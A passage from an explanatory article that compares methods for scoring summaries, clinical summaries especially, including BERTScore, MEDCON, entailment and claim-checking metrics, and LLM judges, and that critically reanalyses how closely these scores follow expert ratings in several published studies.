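3. Each token keeps only its highest similarity with any token in the other text. The average over the reference's tokens is recall, and the average over the summary's tokens is precision. F1 combines them as in ROUGE.

In symbols, for a reference with *n* tokens *x* and a summary with tokens *y*, recall is (1/*n*) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(*x*ᵢ, *y*ⱼ).

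One wrong number hardly affects the score because of the averaging in step 3. Suppose each word in the reference and in C is one token, and changing the temperature doesn't change the other vectors. Then 29 of the 30 tokens match perfectly. The vectors for "36.6" and "39.0" are probably similar, since both are temperatures with the same neighbours. If their similarity is 0.8, recall is (29 + 0.8) ÷ 30, or 0.993. Even if it were zero, recall would be 0.967. In reality, the other vectors also shift a little, because each depends on its context. But C will probably still score higher than A, because C differs from the reference in one place and A differs in many.

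Adding a negation has a similarly small effect on the score. If a summary copies the reference but says that the man "has had no abdominal pain", a doctor would read the opposite of what the record says. But the summary has only one extra token. Every token in the reference still has its match, so recall stays close to 1, and precision is at worst about 30 ÷ 31, or 0.968.

This calculation somewhat understates what the vectors can do. Zhang and colleagues also tested BERTScore on pairs of sentences that look alike but often differ in meaning, and found it more robust than the other metrics they tried. However, their main tests covered 363 translation and image captioning systems, not summaries.

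BERTScore can give rare words more weight, which would make "36.6" count for more than "is". But "anticoagulant" and "ultrasound" are rare too, and they match perfectly in C, so the wrong number still accounts for only part of the score.

BERTScores tend to lie close together. In OpenAI's tutorial, a summary in ordinary prose scores 0.923, and one containing phrases such as "totally avoiding harmful stuff" scores 0.919. To make the scores easier to read, Zhang and colleagues calculate the average score *b* for randomly paired sentences and convert each score *s* to (*s* − *b*) ÷ (1 − *b*). If *b* is 0.85, a score of 0.92 becomes 0.47. This spreads the scores out but leaves their order unchanged, so the metric is no better at telling summaries apart.

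### Matching medical concepts with MEDCON

MEDCON compares only the medical concepts in the reference and the summary. *ACI-BENCH* (2023), a collection of doctors' notes for testing language models, describes the procedure. Software searches both texts for terms in the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), a database that combines many medical vocabularies. It keeps concepts from seven groups, including anatomy, drugs, devices and disorders, and calculates F1 for the two sets.

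A number isn't a concept, so C contains exactly the same medical concepts as the reference and gets full marks. A summary saying that the patient had no abdominal pain would too, because the concept is still there. A might lose points because the software matches strings of letters. It can recognize "blood thinner" as an anticoagulant if the database lists that name, but it is unlikely to find abdominal pain in "his belly has hurt". Medical procedures aren't one of the seven groups, so leaving out the ultrasound might not lower B's score.

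MEDCON can therefore show that a summary omits a disease or adds one that isn't in the reference, but it is a poor test of whether the summary describes the disease correctly. *DischargeSim* (2025), which tests how well language models explain discharge instructions to patients, uses the same kind of concept F1 to measure factual accuracy. Readers of a medical study with a high "factuality" score should check whether the score only counts shared terms.

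*Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization* (2023) used BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MEDCON. All four measure similarity to a reference, and none compares the summary with the source. Agreement between them is weak evidence that a summary is accurate, because all four would score C highly.

### Checking the summary against the source

Metrics for factual consistency compare the summary with the source instead of a reference. Some use entailment models, which estimate whether one text implies another, contradicts it or does neither. SummaC, from 2022, scores pairs of source and summary sentences and combines the results. A simple way to do this is to average the best score for each summary sentence. In C, "His temperature is 39.0 °C" contradicts the note, so the summary can lose a whole sentence's score for the false number instead of credit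 for one word in 30.

A metric that compares pairs of sentences could give an accurate summary a very low score. B's only sentence combines the man's age, his pain and his anticoagulant, which come from three different sentences in the note, and none of those sentences implies all of B. Good summaries often combine facts from several places, especially when the source is long.

Question-answering metrics such as QAFactEval, also from 2022, check details one at a time. The program picks a detail in the summary, writes a question about it, answers the question from the source and compares that answer with the detail. For C, the question might be "What is the man's temperature?", and the answers would be 39.0 °C from the summary and 36.6 °C from the note. According to Dai and colleagues, these metrics usually start by finding named entities such as people, and specialized fields may lack good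 software for finding the relevant entities. They also cite a 2024 comparison in which entailment and question-answering metrics followed human judgments fairly well on news but hardly at all on biomedical texts.

FActScore, from 2023, has a language model split a text into atomic facts, which are short statements that each make one claim. The score is the share of these facts that the evidence supports. C makes about six claims: the man is 77, he has had abdominal pain for three days, his temperature is 39.0 °C, he takes an anticoagulant, an ultrasound has been requested, and it is not yet done. Five are correct, so C scores 83%. Unlike the share of correct sentences, this score doesn't depend on how the writer divides the text into sentences, though it does depend on how finely the model splits the claims. It also still gives a wrong temperature the same weight as a wrong age.

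### Finding what the summary leaves out

B scores 100% on claim checking because everything in it is true, but a summary that gave only the man's age would score the same. Dejl, Barry and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensiveness Metrics for Automatic Evaluation of Factual Recall in Text Generation*, point out that early claim checkers focused on precision and neglected recall. Entailment and questions written from the summary also neglect recall, since they never test facts the summary omits.

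One later remedy was to set a target number of facts, *K*, and calculate recall as *S* ÷ *K*, capped at 1, where *S* is the number of supported facts in the text. With a target of five, B gets 3 ÷ 5, or 60%, and A gets 100%. But a text with five trivial facts would also get 100%, and the score doesn't show what is missing.

Dejl and colleagues instead look for the missing facts themselves. They define comprehensiveness as the number of relevant source facts that the text covers, divided by the number it covers plus the number it misses. They tried three ways of finding these facts:

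- **Entailment.** A language model splits the text and the source into atomic facts, removes irrelevant ones and compares the rest. A source fact counts as covered if a fact in the text implies it. With 10 facts in the text and 50 in the source, this takes 3,450 comparisons, because the method also compares the source facts with one another to find duplicates.
- **Question answering.** The model writes questions about both texts, answers them from each and compares only answers to the same question. This takes less work and lets the model use more context. The researchers added a tool for converting units, because the model was poor at comparing quantities such as lengths in different units.
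- **Direct listing.** The model receives everything at once and lists the covered and missing facts.

Direct listing needed the least computing and was surprisingly effective compared with the two longer procedures, but it was less robust, and its results were less detailed and harder to interpret. The tests used answers to questions, not summaries, and a question makes clear which facts are relevant. Because a summary comes with no question, someone has to tell the model who will read it and why, or the model will choose the important facts by its own standards.

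### Asking a language model for a score

LLM judges have become a standard tool. Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues (*LLJ Cards*, 2026) attribute their popularity to low cost, flexibility and good agreement with people, but also describe many documented problems with their validity and reliability. They note that studies using LLM judges for summaries rarely make clear what kind of summaries are being judged, or for what purpose.

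Many later judges are based on G-Eval, from 2023. OpenAI's tutorial uses a simplified version with GPT-4. For each quality, the judge receives a definition, a list of steps, the source and the summary, and returns a whole number, usually from 1 to 5. It needs no reference summary. To make finer distinctions than whole numbers allow, the original G-Eval averages the possible scores, weighted by the probability the model assigns to each. If the model gives 4 a probability of 60% and 5 a probability of 40%, the result is 4.4.

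What a judge measures depends on its rubric, the written definition of each quality. Under OpenAI's rubric for "consistency", the judge looks for claims that the source doesn't support, which corresponds to factual accuracy. The rubric for "relevance" combines comprehensiveness and conciseness in one score, because the judge checks both whether the summary covers the main points and whether it contains irrelevant or redundant information. A judge could give both A and B a 4 for relevance, A because of its padding and B because of its omissions, and the reader couldn't tell from the scores which problem each one had. Measuring the two qualities separately requires a rubric for each.

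A score without an explanation is also hard to check. GPT-4 gave full marks for fluency to a summary that begins "OpenAI aims to AGI benefits all humanity". The rubric allows "few or no errors" at that level, so GPT-4 may have missed the mistake or treated it as acceptable. Asking the judge to quote any faulty passage before giving a score would make such cases easier to review.

### Automating key-fact scoring with FineSurE

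*FineSurE* uses a language model and two prompts for key-fact scoring. For the first prompt, the model reads the source and the summary, assigns each summary sentence to one of nine categories, and gives a short reason. Seven categories are specific types of error, such as a wrong entity or information from outside the source, and the other two are "other error" and "no error". For the second prompt, the model matches the key facts to the summary's sentences. A program then calculates the three percentages.

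People compile the list of key facts if possible. Otherwise a language model extracts it from a reference summary, so the list will lack any important fact the reference omits. Min and colleagues largely avoid this problem by having GPT-4o extract the key facts from the source.

The sentence labels show where the errors are, but *FineSurE*'s error types were not very reliable in 2024. GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 92% when deciding whether a sentence contained an error, but named the right type of error only 53% of the time on average, compared with 14% for random guessing among the seven types. Newer models may well do better, but anyone reporting how often each type of error occurs should first check a sample of the labels by hand.

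Having the judge make small decisions can also make the scores more repeatable. A judge may give different answers to the same prompt, even at settings meant to prevent this. Across three runs with GPT-4, *FineSurE*'s agreement with itself was 0.91 for conciseness, compared with 0.76 for G-Eval, but the two were nearly equal for factual accuracy (0.92 and 0.91). A repeatable score can still be wrong, since a judge can make the same mistake every time.

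Automated key-fact scoring still has the weaknesses of scoring by hand. Splitting the summary into claims would stop the accuracy score from depending on sentence length, but someone would still have to decide which key facts matter most.

### Biases of LLM judges

GPT-4's reversals in Chen and colleagues' 2025 study showed that position bias affects judges that compare two summaries. A researcher can run every comparison in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties. This doubles the number of comparisons but shows how often the order changed the verdict. Scoring each summary on its own avoids the problem.

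A judge may also prefer its own writing. Min and colleagues (2025) compared the scores four models gave their own summaries with the average scores the other models gave those summaries. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its own work more favourably than the others did, while Llama 3.1 70B rated its own less favourably. Self-preference isn't universal, so correcting every judge by the same amount would make some of them worse. A judge that rates its own summaries highly might be generous to every model, so its scores for other models' summaries are worth checking too.

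This bias is a problem because the best judges are often among the models being judged. Across the four models and two languages that Min and colleagues tested, the correlation between skill at summarizing and skill at judging was 0.71. The sample is small, but the result fits the common practice of choosing the strongest available model as the judge. *FineSurE* used GPT-4 Turbo as its default judge, and GPT-4 Turbo came first for completeness in a comparison of eight models. That ranking may be right, but a judge from another company would have removed the doubt. Dai and colleagues cite evidence that judges can also favour related models, so the judge should come from a different model family from the systems under test.

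Length bias, a preference for longer texts, is well known from research on chatbot answers. Measurements from that research don't transfer directly to summaries, because a longer summary may deserve a higher score for comprehensiveness and a lower one for conciseness. A researcher can test for the bias by adding true but unimportant sentences to a summary, such as those about the daughter and the reading glasses in A. The conciseness score should fall, while the accuracy and comprehensiveness scores should stay the same. If those two scores rise, the judge is giving credit for length.

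Scores also depend on the prompt and on the version of the model, which a company can replace at any time. Chehbouni and colleagues recommend reporting the exact model, the date of use, the full prompt, the settings, how the final score was calculated and which other prompts the researchers tried. The other prompts matter because researchers who try ten and report only the one that agreed best with experts will make the judge look better than it is.

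### Choosing a metric for each quality

For new evaluations in 2026, claim checking and LLM judges are the most useful of these methods because they can compare a summary with its source and measure a chosen quality. ROUGE and BERTScore are still common in published studies and allow comparison with older results. The table shows what each method can detect when it works as intended.

| Method | What it needs besides the summary | Comprehensiveness | Factual accuracy | Conciseness |
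|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE | Reference | Partly, if the wording is similar | No | Partly, through precision |
| BLEU | Reference | Only through the brevity penalty | No | Partly, through precision |
| BERTScore | Reference | Partly | Hardly at all | Partly, through precision |
| MEDCON | Reference and medical database | Medical terms only | Added terms, but not wrong numbers or negations | Extra medical terms only |
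| Entailment (SummaC) | Source | No | Yes, but weak on sentences that combine facts | No |
| Questions from the summary (QAFactEval) | Source | No | Yes, for the details it asks about | No |
| Claim checking (FActScore) | Source or other evidence | No | Yes | No |
| Search for missing facts (Dejl and colleagues) | Source and a question or purpose | Yes | No | No |
| LLM judge with a rubric (G-Eval) | Source | Yes, with its own rubric | Yes | Yes, with its own rubric |
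| Automated key-fact scoring (*FineSurE*) | Source and key facts | Yes | Yes, by sentence | Yes, by sentence |

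## How closely automatic scores follow expert ratings

A metric can give its highest score to the system experts rate best and still fail to identify a bad summary of a particular patient. A published correlation may describe agreement with experts on either systems or individual summaries.

### Agreement about systems and about single summaries

Suppose *N* systems each summarise the same *M* sources. Let *x*ᵢⱼ be the metric's score for system *i*'s summary of source *j*, and *z*ᵢⱼ the experts' score for the same summary. *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods* (Deutsch, Dror and Roth, 2021) gives a formula for the correlation at each level. In both formulas, "corr" can be Pearson's, Spearman's or Kendall's coefficient.

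- System-level correlation = corr(x̄ᵢ, z̄ᵢ) across the *N* systems, where x̄ᵢ and z̄ᵢ are system *i*'s average scores over all *M* sources.
- Item-level correlation = (1/*M*) Σⱼ corr(*x*ᵢⱼ, *z*ᵢⱼ). For each source, "corr" compares the scores of the *N* summaries, and the formula averages the *M* results.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation in Text Summarization* (2020) uses the same two definitions. Some studies instead pool all *N* × *M* summaries and calculate a single coefficient, regardless of which source each summary belongs to.

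The three methods can give very different answers. In this made-up example, each cell shows the experts' score followed by the metric's.

| System | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 5 and 60 | 4 and 50 | 3 and 40 | 4 and 50 |
| Q | 3 and 40 | 5 and 30 | 1 and 50 | 3 and 40 |
| R | 1 and 20 | 3 and 40 | 2 and 30 | 2 and 30 |

The system-level correlation, calculated from the averages, is 1. The correlation on source 1 is also 1. On source 2 the metric gives the experts' favourite summary the lowest score, and on source 3 it gives their least favourite the highest. The correlation is −0.5 on each of these two sources, so the item-level correlation is (1 − 0.5 − 0.5) ÷ 3 = 0. Pooling all nine summaries gives a Pearson correlation of 0.41.

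A hospital could rely on this metric to choose between P, Q and R, because the errors on single summaries cancel out in the averages, but it couldn't rely on the metric to flag bad summaries of individual patients. The pooled correlation is harder to interpret, because it mixes differences between systems with differences between sources. If a messy record lowers both the experts' and the metric's scores for every system, the pooled correlation rises, even if the metric can't distinguish between two summaries of that record.

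System-level correlations depend on how much the systems differ. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022) recalculated them in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics* using only pairs of systems with similar automatic scores, since small differences are common in practice. For these pairs, their best estimate of ROUGE's correlation with human judgments was near 0, so a metric that separates good systems from bad ones may still be useless for choosing between two good ones.

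### Agreement by quality in the Moscow pilot

In the Moscow pilot by Vasilev and colleagues, agreement between automatic scores and expert ratings varied with the quality being judged. Four doctors wrote the reference summaries for 30 records of 1,450 to 4,216 words. Working in small groups, eighteen experts agreed on a score from 1 to 5 for each of the 180 summaries on each of five criteria. They also judged whether each summary contained a hallucination, giving it 1 point if it did and 5 if it didn't.

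The table gives Spearman correlations between the experts' scores and four metrics, pooled over all 180 summaries. METEOR matches words and counts different forms of the same word as a match. The last column is BERTScore's system-level correlation, calculated from the six systems' average scores in the follow-up by Borisov and colleagues.

| Experts' criterion | ROUGE-L | BLEU | METEOR | BERTScore | BERTScore, system level |
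|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.46 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.99 |
| Comprehensiveness ("recall") | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.53 | 0.90 |
| Conciseness ("redundancy") | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.74 |
| Factual accuracy ("hallucinations") | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.23 | 0.75 |
| Coherence and structure | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| Grammar and terminology | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 0.41 |

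BERTScore agrees best with the experts on most criteria, but even its correlation of 0.57 for relevance leaves about two thirds of the variation in the experts' rankings unexplained. Agreement is much weaker for conciseness and weakest for factual accuracy. This order is expected because the metrics measure similarity to a reference, and a summary loses many matching words when it omits a topic but only one when it gives a wrong temperature.

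The correlation of 0.57 is hard to judge because the study reports only the scores each group agreed on, not how closely individual radiologists' scores matched. BERTScore is almost as good as a colleague at matching a radiologist's scores if two radiologists' scores correlate at 0.6, but far worse if they correlate at 0.9. According to Borisov and colleagues, radiologists who mainly see cancer patients expected details of past therapy and tumour markers, which a radiologist reading preventive scans would call redundant. Such differences may partly explain the low correlations for conciseness.

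BERTScore did far better at ranking the six systems, whose average relevance ranged from 2.4 to 3.8. But the best two, with relevance scores of 3.83 and 3.80, had the same BERTScore of 0.77. With only six systems, a coefficient of 0.74 could easily arise by chance.

### Detecting hallucinations

The average scores imply that the experts found hallucinations in 51 of the 180 summaries. Because this rating is yes-or-no and the metrics give finely graded scores, the highest Spearman correlation possible with this split is 0.78, even for a metric that scores every faulty summary below every clean one. BERTScore's correlation of 0.23 means that if we pick one summary with a hallucination and one without, it gives the faulty one the lower score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

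Vasilev and colleagues also tried two LLM judges, Qwen3-14b and Mistral-small-24b, which found only two of nine hallucinations that the experts had found. The nine appear to come from the 30 summaries by one system, Qwen3-32B, since its average score implies exactly nine faulty summaries. The 22% detection rate therefore applies to only one system, and one more detection would have raised it to 33%.

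The judges' written comments were sometimes more accurate than their scores. One judge's comments correctly identified that a summary gave the patient's age as "not specified" although the record said 77, but the judge deducted the points from grammar and terminology. It did the same when a summary described a patient as "in serious condition" without support in the record. Such misplaced deductions weaken the correlation for both criteria, so anyone using a judge to find errors should read its comments as well as its scores. These judges were small models that run on a hospital's own computers, so the study is weak evidence about the much stronger models available in 2026.

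### The headline figure and the mislabelled models

The abstract of the pilot reports a correlation of 0.688 with expert opinion for relevance. No single metric achieved this. The researchers fitted a regression, a formula that predicts the experts' score from a weighted sum of the automatic metrics and Mistral's scores, and 0.688 is the correlation between the predictions and the experts' actual scores. BERTScore alone reached 0.610 and Mistral's relevance score alone 0.585. (These are Pearson correlations, so BERTScore's differs from the Spearman figure in the table.)

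The researchers measured the correlation on the same 180 summaries they used to fit the weights, so part of it may be due to chance. With six metrics and six judge scores as predictors, the standard statistical correction reduces the correlation from 0.688 to about 0.66. That correction treats the summaries as independent, but six were written from each patient's record. A better test would be to fit the formula on summaries of some patients' records and use it to predict the scores for the others.

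Even on its own data, the formula has a typical error of 0.94 points on the five-point scale, compared with about 1.30 from giving every summary the average score. For hallucinations, the full set of predictors explains only 13% of the variance in the experts' scores.

The regression table also has an error: the rows for recall and redundancy contain identical figures, including a correlation of 0.377 for BERTScore alone. This is closer to BERTScore's Spearman correlation for redundancy (0.33) than to the one for recall (0.53), so the recall row is probably wrong. The paper's regression results for comprehensiveness are therefore unusable.

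More seriously, the two Moscow papers attach the same average scores to different model names. In the pilot, Qwen3-32B averages 3.8 for relevance and the Llama model with 3 billion parameters averages 2.4. In the follow-up, Qwen3-32B has 2.60 and the small Llama has 3.80. Only the largest model, Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters, has the same scores in both. At least one paper must have mislabelled five of the six models, so neither can be relied on to rank the models. The correlations depend only on matching each expert score with the right metric score, not on the model names, and a mismatch would be unlikely to produce a system-level correlation of 0.99.

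The papers also differ on what the metrics compared the summaries with. The pilot describes reference summaries by four doctors, but according to the follow-up, no ideal summaries existed and the summaries could be compared only with the source. The BLEU averages of 0.06 to 0.12 fit the pilot's account better. If a summary a tenth as long as its record were scored against that record, BLEU's brevity penalty would multiply the score by e^(1 − 10), or about 0.0001, making it practically zero.

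### LLM judges on different rating scales

Borisov and colleagues had six open models with 21 to 33 billion parameters judge the same 180 summaries on scales of 4, 5, 7 and 10 points. They measured agreement with the experts by Kendall's *W*, which is 1 if all raters rank the summaries identically. If *m* raters have an average Spearman correlation of *r* with one another, then

*W* = (1 + (*m* − 1)*r*) ÷ *m*

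For two raters this becomes *W* = (*r* + 1) ÷ 2, so a *W* of 0.5 means no correlation at all.

The two raters here are the judge and the expert group's agreed score. The significance markers in the scale comparison confirm this, because they begin at 0.59, the threshold for two raters and 180 summaries. For three raters it would be about 0.39. With two raters, the correlation is 2*W* − 1, assuming the usual correction for tied scores. The table shows *W* for Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, the judge that agreed best with the experts on relevance and completeness, with the equivalent correlation in brackets.

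| Criterion | 4 points | 5 points | 7 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 0.72 (0.44) | 0.76 (0.52) | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.74 (0.48) |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.62 (0.24) | 0.73 (0.46) | 0.72 (0.44) | 0.71 (0.42) |
| Conciseness | 0.59 (0.18) | 0.57 (0.14) | 0.54 (0.08) | 0.64 (0.28) |

The paper describes the agreement on relevance and completeness as moderate to high, but the highest *W*, 0.76, corresponds to a correlation of only 0.52, no better than BERTScore in the pilot. For conciseness, the judge was nearly useless on most scales. Another judge, Granite 4.0, had a *W* of 0.41 for conciseness on the ten-point scale. This corresponds to a correlation of −0.18, meaning that summaries the experts found padded tended to score slightly higher.

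No scale was best throughout. Four of the six judges agreed most closely with the experts on relevance when using the five-point scale, and four did on completeness, but the ten-point scale often worked better for conciseness. The differences are mostly small. A judge may also use the numbers inconsistently. For example, Mistral rated one summary's completeness 3 out of 4, 4 out of 5, 6 out of 7 and 4 out of 10, although it listed the same faults each time.

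All six judges had their best overall agreement, or tied for it, when the prompt described only the two ends of the scale. Describing every point was never best overall. Mistral's overall correlation, for example, was 0.30 without descriptions, 0.32 with the ends described and 0.24 with every point described. The researchers suspect that judges given a long list of conditions lower the score whenever one isn't met, even if the summary is mostly right.

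Training in the local language may help, though less consistently than the paper suggests. T-Pro 2.0 is Qwen3-32B trained further on Russian texts. The paper reports better agreement for it than for the original on every criterion and scale. Its table supports this for the 4-, 5- and 7-point scales, apart from a few ties. On the 10-point scale, the original did better on four of the five criteria.

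For hallucinations, *W* ranged from 0.37 to 0.55, which corresponds to correlations between −0.26 and 0.10. Most judges had negative correlations, which are more likely to result from a coding mistake than from judges flagging clean summaries more often than faulty ones. The follow-up defines 1 as "hallucination present", but its averages match the pilot's only if 1 means "no hallucination". If the experts' scores were reversed and the judges' were not, the correlations would range from −0.10 to 0.26, which would still mean poor detection.

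Correlation also doesn't show whether a judge's scores are too high. In the pilot, Qwen3-14b gave the 30 summaries by Qwen3-32B an average of 5.0 for relevance, and Mistral gave them 4.4. The experts' average was 3.8 or 2.6, depending on which paper has the right label. A hospital that accepted every summary a judge scored 4 or higher would accept many that its doctors would reject.

### Similarity and the strength of a preference

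In *Adapted Large Language Models Can Outperform Medical Experts in Clinical Text Summarization*, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2024, ten physicians compared summaries by GPT-4 with summaries by medical experts. Five radiologists read radiology reports, and five hospital doctors read patient questions and progress notes. For each task, every physician saw the same 100 inputs and chose, on a five-point scale, which summary was more complete, contained less false information and contained less unimportant information. Overall, they preferred the model's summary in 36% of cases and the expert's in 19%, and found the two equivalent in 45%. This comparison did not directly test automatic metrics.

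The researchers then correlated these preferences with BLEU, ROUGE-L, BERTScore and MEDCON, and found correlations of only about 0.2. BLEU correlated most with completeness, while BERTScore and MEDCON correlated most with correctness. They concluded that word-matching metrics such as BLEU are better for measuring completeness, and that BERTScore and MEDCON are better for measuring correctness.

The correlations concern the strength of the preference and ignore its direction, so that conclusion doesn't follow. Each metric measured how similar the model's summary was to the expert's. Suppose only the expert confused left and right in one report, and only the model did in another. In both cases the texts differ and the physicians have a strong preference, so both count equally as evidence for the metric. A correlation of 0.2 therefore means that physicians had slightly stronger preferences when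 the two texts were less alike. It provides no evidence about whether a summary with a higher BERTScore is better.

The expert summaries were also a doubtful standard, because the physicians preferred the model's version more often than the expert's. A model could therefore improve by becoming less similar to the expert's summary. *Scientific Evidence for Clinical Text Summarization Using Large Language Models* questions whether the design and evaluation method support the claim that models outperformed the experts.

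### Agreement on other kinds of text

The Moscow figures come from one hospital system, so results on other material are a useful check. *LLM-ReSum* compares 14 metrics and several LLM judges with human ratings on seven collections of summaries. It focuses on evaluation without reference summaries, so the word-matching metrics presumably compare each summary with its source. The table gives correlations for factual accuracy, with a majority vote of three small open models in the last column.

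| Collection | Level | BLEU | ROUGE-L | BERTScore | SummaC | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SummEval (news) | Systems | −0.21 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Arxiv (research papers) | Systems | −0.61 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| GovReport (government reports) | Systems | 0.33 | −0.06 | −0.46 | 0.21 | 0.34 |
| PatentSumEval (patents) | Systems | −0.80 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.60 |
| TLDR (Reddit posts) | Summaries | −0.02 | 0.24 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
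| QAGS-XSUM (news) | Summaries | −0.11 | −0.02 | 0.02 | 0.37 | 0.62 |
| QAGS-CNN/DM (news) | Summaries | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.65 |

Whether the correlations are across systems or single summaries can be inferred from the data. Each QAGS collection contains only one system, so its figures must be for single summaries. On TLDR, coefficients as small as 0.05 are highly significant, which would be impossible if they were computed across its eight systems. Some of the variation probably comes from this mixture of levels, though the paper attributes it mainly to subject and document length. ROUGE-L's correlation falls from 0.55 on SummEval to 0.24 on TLDR, as one would expect when moving from systems to single summaries.

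The single-summary results are clearest on the two QAGS collections, where SummaC and the LLM judges, which are designed to check a summary against its source, follow human ratings of accuracy much better than ROUGE-L and BERTScore do. On TLDR, though, the judges are no better than BERTScore.

The judges did worse on long documents. On GovReport, their correlation with human ratings of coverage was 0, compared with 0.55 for ROUGE-L and 0.58 for SummaC. The paper attributes this to the length of the reports, which it lists as 27,631 words on average. But it also lists an average of 105 words for the QAGS-XSUM summaries, which are single sentences, so the lengths are probably in characters. The reports would then average roughly 4,600 words, about as long as the longest Moscow records. Small judges may therefore do poorly even on documents of ordinary length. Current models handle far longer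 texts, and a new test could give a different result.

The patent results are even less certain. The judges reached a correlation of 1.0 for some qualities, which the paper calls near-perfect. But the coefficients move in steps of 0.2, which is only possible if the ranking includes only five of the collection's six systems, and five systems make just ten pairs. On the same systems, ROUGE-1 had a correlation of 0.80 for accuracy and BLEU had −0.80. The paper argues that word matching suits patents because legal terms must stay exact, but this doesn't explain BLEU's negative correlation, since BLEU also matches words.

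Not all of the raters were experts. Crowd workers rated the QAGS summaries, and three master's students in computer science and engineering rated the patent summaries. Most of the summaries also come from systems older than today's language models, and the newer models' mistakes may be harder to spot.

### When simple word overlap does well

*Real-World Summarization* (Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood, 2025) found that simple word overlap followed human judgments of hallucination almost as closely as a recent entailment model did. The study examined hotel highlights, which are very short advertising summaries of a hotel's description. About 20 crowd workers judged each of 120 highlights, not counting workers excluded for missing an obvious error. The share of a highlight's words that also occur in the description had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the share of workers who found no hallucination.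 The correlation was 0.57 for BERTScore, 0.67 for the recent entailment model and only 0.08 for an older one, so metrics of the same type can differ widely in how closely they follow human ratings.

This contradicts the Moscow result less than it seems to, because the metric compares the highlight with its source description instead of a reference. An invented detail, such as a view of the Hudson River from a hotel in Dubai, adds words that aren't in the description. In a one-sentence text, a few such words change the score a lot.

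Word overlap works less well when an error changes only one word. In the clinical note about the man with abdominal pain, candidate C gives a false temperature, but 27 of its 30 words (90%) also occur in the source. Candidate A is entirely correct but is worded differently from the source, so only 32 of its 44 words (73%) occur there. Word overlap would rank candidate C first.

The correlation also fell sharply when the ratings were worse. In a second test, crowd workers marked exactly where errors occurred in 496 highlights, with only two workers per highlight. The number of workers who found no error had a correlation of 0.17 with word overlap and 0.22 with the recent entailment model. Only 24% of these workers passed the attention checks. When the company's own specialists examined a sample of the marked passages, they found no error in slightly over half. Part of the drop must therefore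 come from the raters, and part from replacing the verdict of 20 people with a count of 0, 1 or 2.

Schmidtová and colleagues used the same ratings to test LLM judges and concluded that none agreed with the workers as well as the workers agreed with one another. But in their own results for the shorter hotel descriptions, GPT-4o did about as well as the workers. The passages it marked overlapped with those marked by the two groups of workers at F1 scores of 0.27 and 0.29, and the two groups overlapped with each other at 0.28. GPT-4o marked about twice as many passages as either group, so it probably raised many false alarms, but the workers' ratings are too unreliable to show how many.

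## When experts and automatic scores pick different winners

A metric that correlates weakly with expert ratings can still identify the right system. In most of the studies below, the summaries with the highest automatic scores were not the ones readers preferred, and the design of each study explains much of the disagreement.

### References in the model's own style

When an emergency department admits a patient, a doctor there writes a handoff note for the ward. *Developing and Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Emergency Medicine Handoff Notes* (Hartman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built to draft these notes at a New York hospital. A rule-based program filled in test results, vital signs and medications, and a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters wrote the rest. For each of 50 patients, three emergency physicians scored the system's note and the original physician's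 note from 1 to 5.

| Measure | Model's notes | Physicians' notes |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-2 | 0.322 | 0.088 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.391 | 0.154 |
| BERTScore precision | 0.859 | 0.796 |
| SCALE (agreement with the source) | 0.691 | 0.456 |
| Reviewers: usefulness | 4.04 | 4.36 |
| Reviewers: completeness | 4.00 | 4.16 |
| Reviewers: correctness | 4.52 | 4.90 |
| Reviewers: patient safety | 4.06 | 4.50 |

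The model did better than the physicians on every automatic score, but reviewers rated the physicians higher on every measure. The physicians' lead may be larger than the table shows, because the paper's counts of how often reviewers gave each score imply averages of 4.37 for the physicians and 3.97 for the model on usefulness, and 4.21 and 3.89 on completeness.

The reference summaries favored the model. Because the hospital's handoff notes varied in quality, an informatics specialist and the three reviewers spent about 200 hours revising them. The revised notes for 1,500 patients were used to train the model, and those for another 100 served as references. The model had therefore learned to write like the references, while the doctors on shift had written their notes before the revision.

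Those doctors also used jargon and shortcuts, which Hartman and colleagues say automatic metrics penalize. For the man with abdominal pain, a hurried doctor might write "77M, abd pain 3d, T 36.6, on AC, US pending". Another doctor would find all five key facts in this note, but it shares only "pain" and "36.6" with the reference summary, so its ROUGE-1 score is 10%, compared with 97% for Candidate C, which has the false temperature.

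The reviewers had helped to build the system, which makes their preference for the physicians' notes more convincing. But the paper doesn't mention hiding which notes the model wrote, so distrust of machine-written text could have lowered the model's scores.

The reviewers rated safety assuming that nobody would correct the notes before use. They saw no life-threatening risk in any note, but they gave the model's notes the second-worst safety score in 11 of 150 ratings and gave the physicians' notes that score once. The main causes were missing information and faulty logic. No hallucination got a safety score below 4, so a study that counted only hallucinations would have missed most of the safety risk.

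### Summaries that readers prefer to the reference

An attorney for the US Supreme Court writes an official summary of each decision, called a syllabus, which the justices approve. In *CASESUMM*, Heddaya, MacMillan and colleagues (2025) used these syllabuses as references for summaries by GPT-4 Turbo and by a small Mistral model fine-tuned on 5,455 syllabuses. On 622 other cases, the Mistral model scored higher than GPT-4 Turbo on both ROUGE-2 (23.0 to 19.2) and BERTScore (65.1 to 64.6).

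Second- and third-year law students then compared five summaries of each opinion without knowing who had written them. These were the syllabus, one summary by each model, and one each from the legal information services Oyez and Westlaw. The students ranked the summaries on including relevant information, excluding irrelevant information, clarity and legal style, and counted factual errors. The 57 readings of 33 cases were enough to reliably detect only differences of about half a rank or more.

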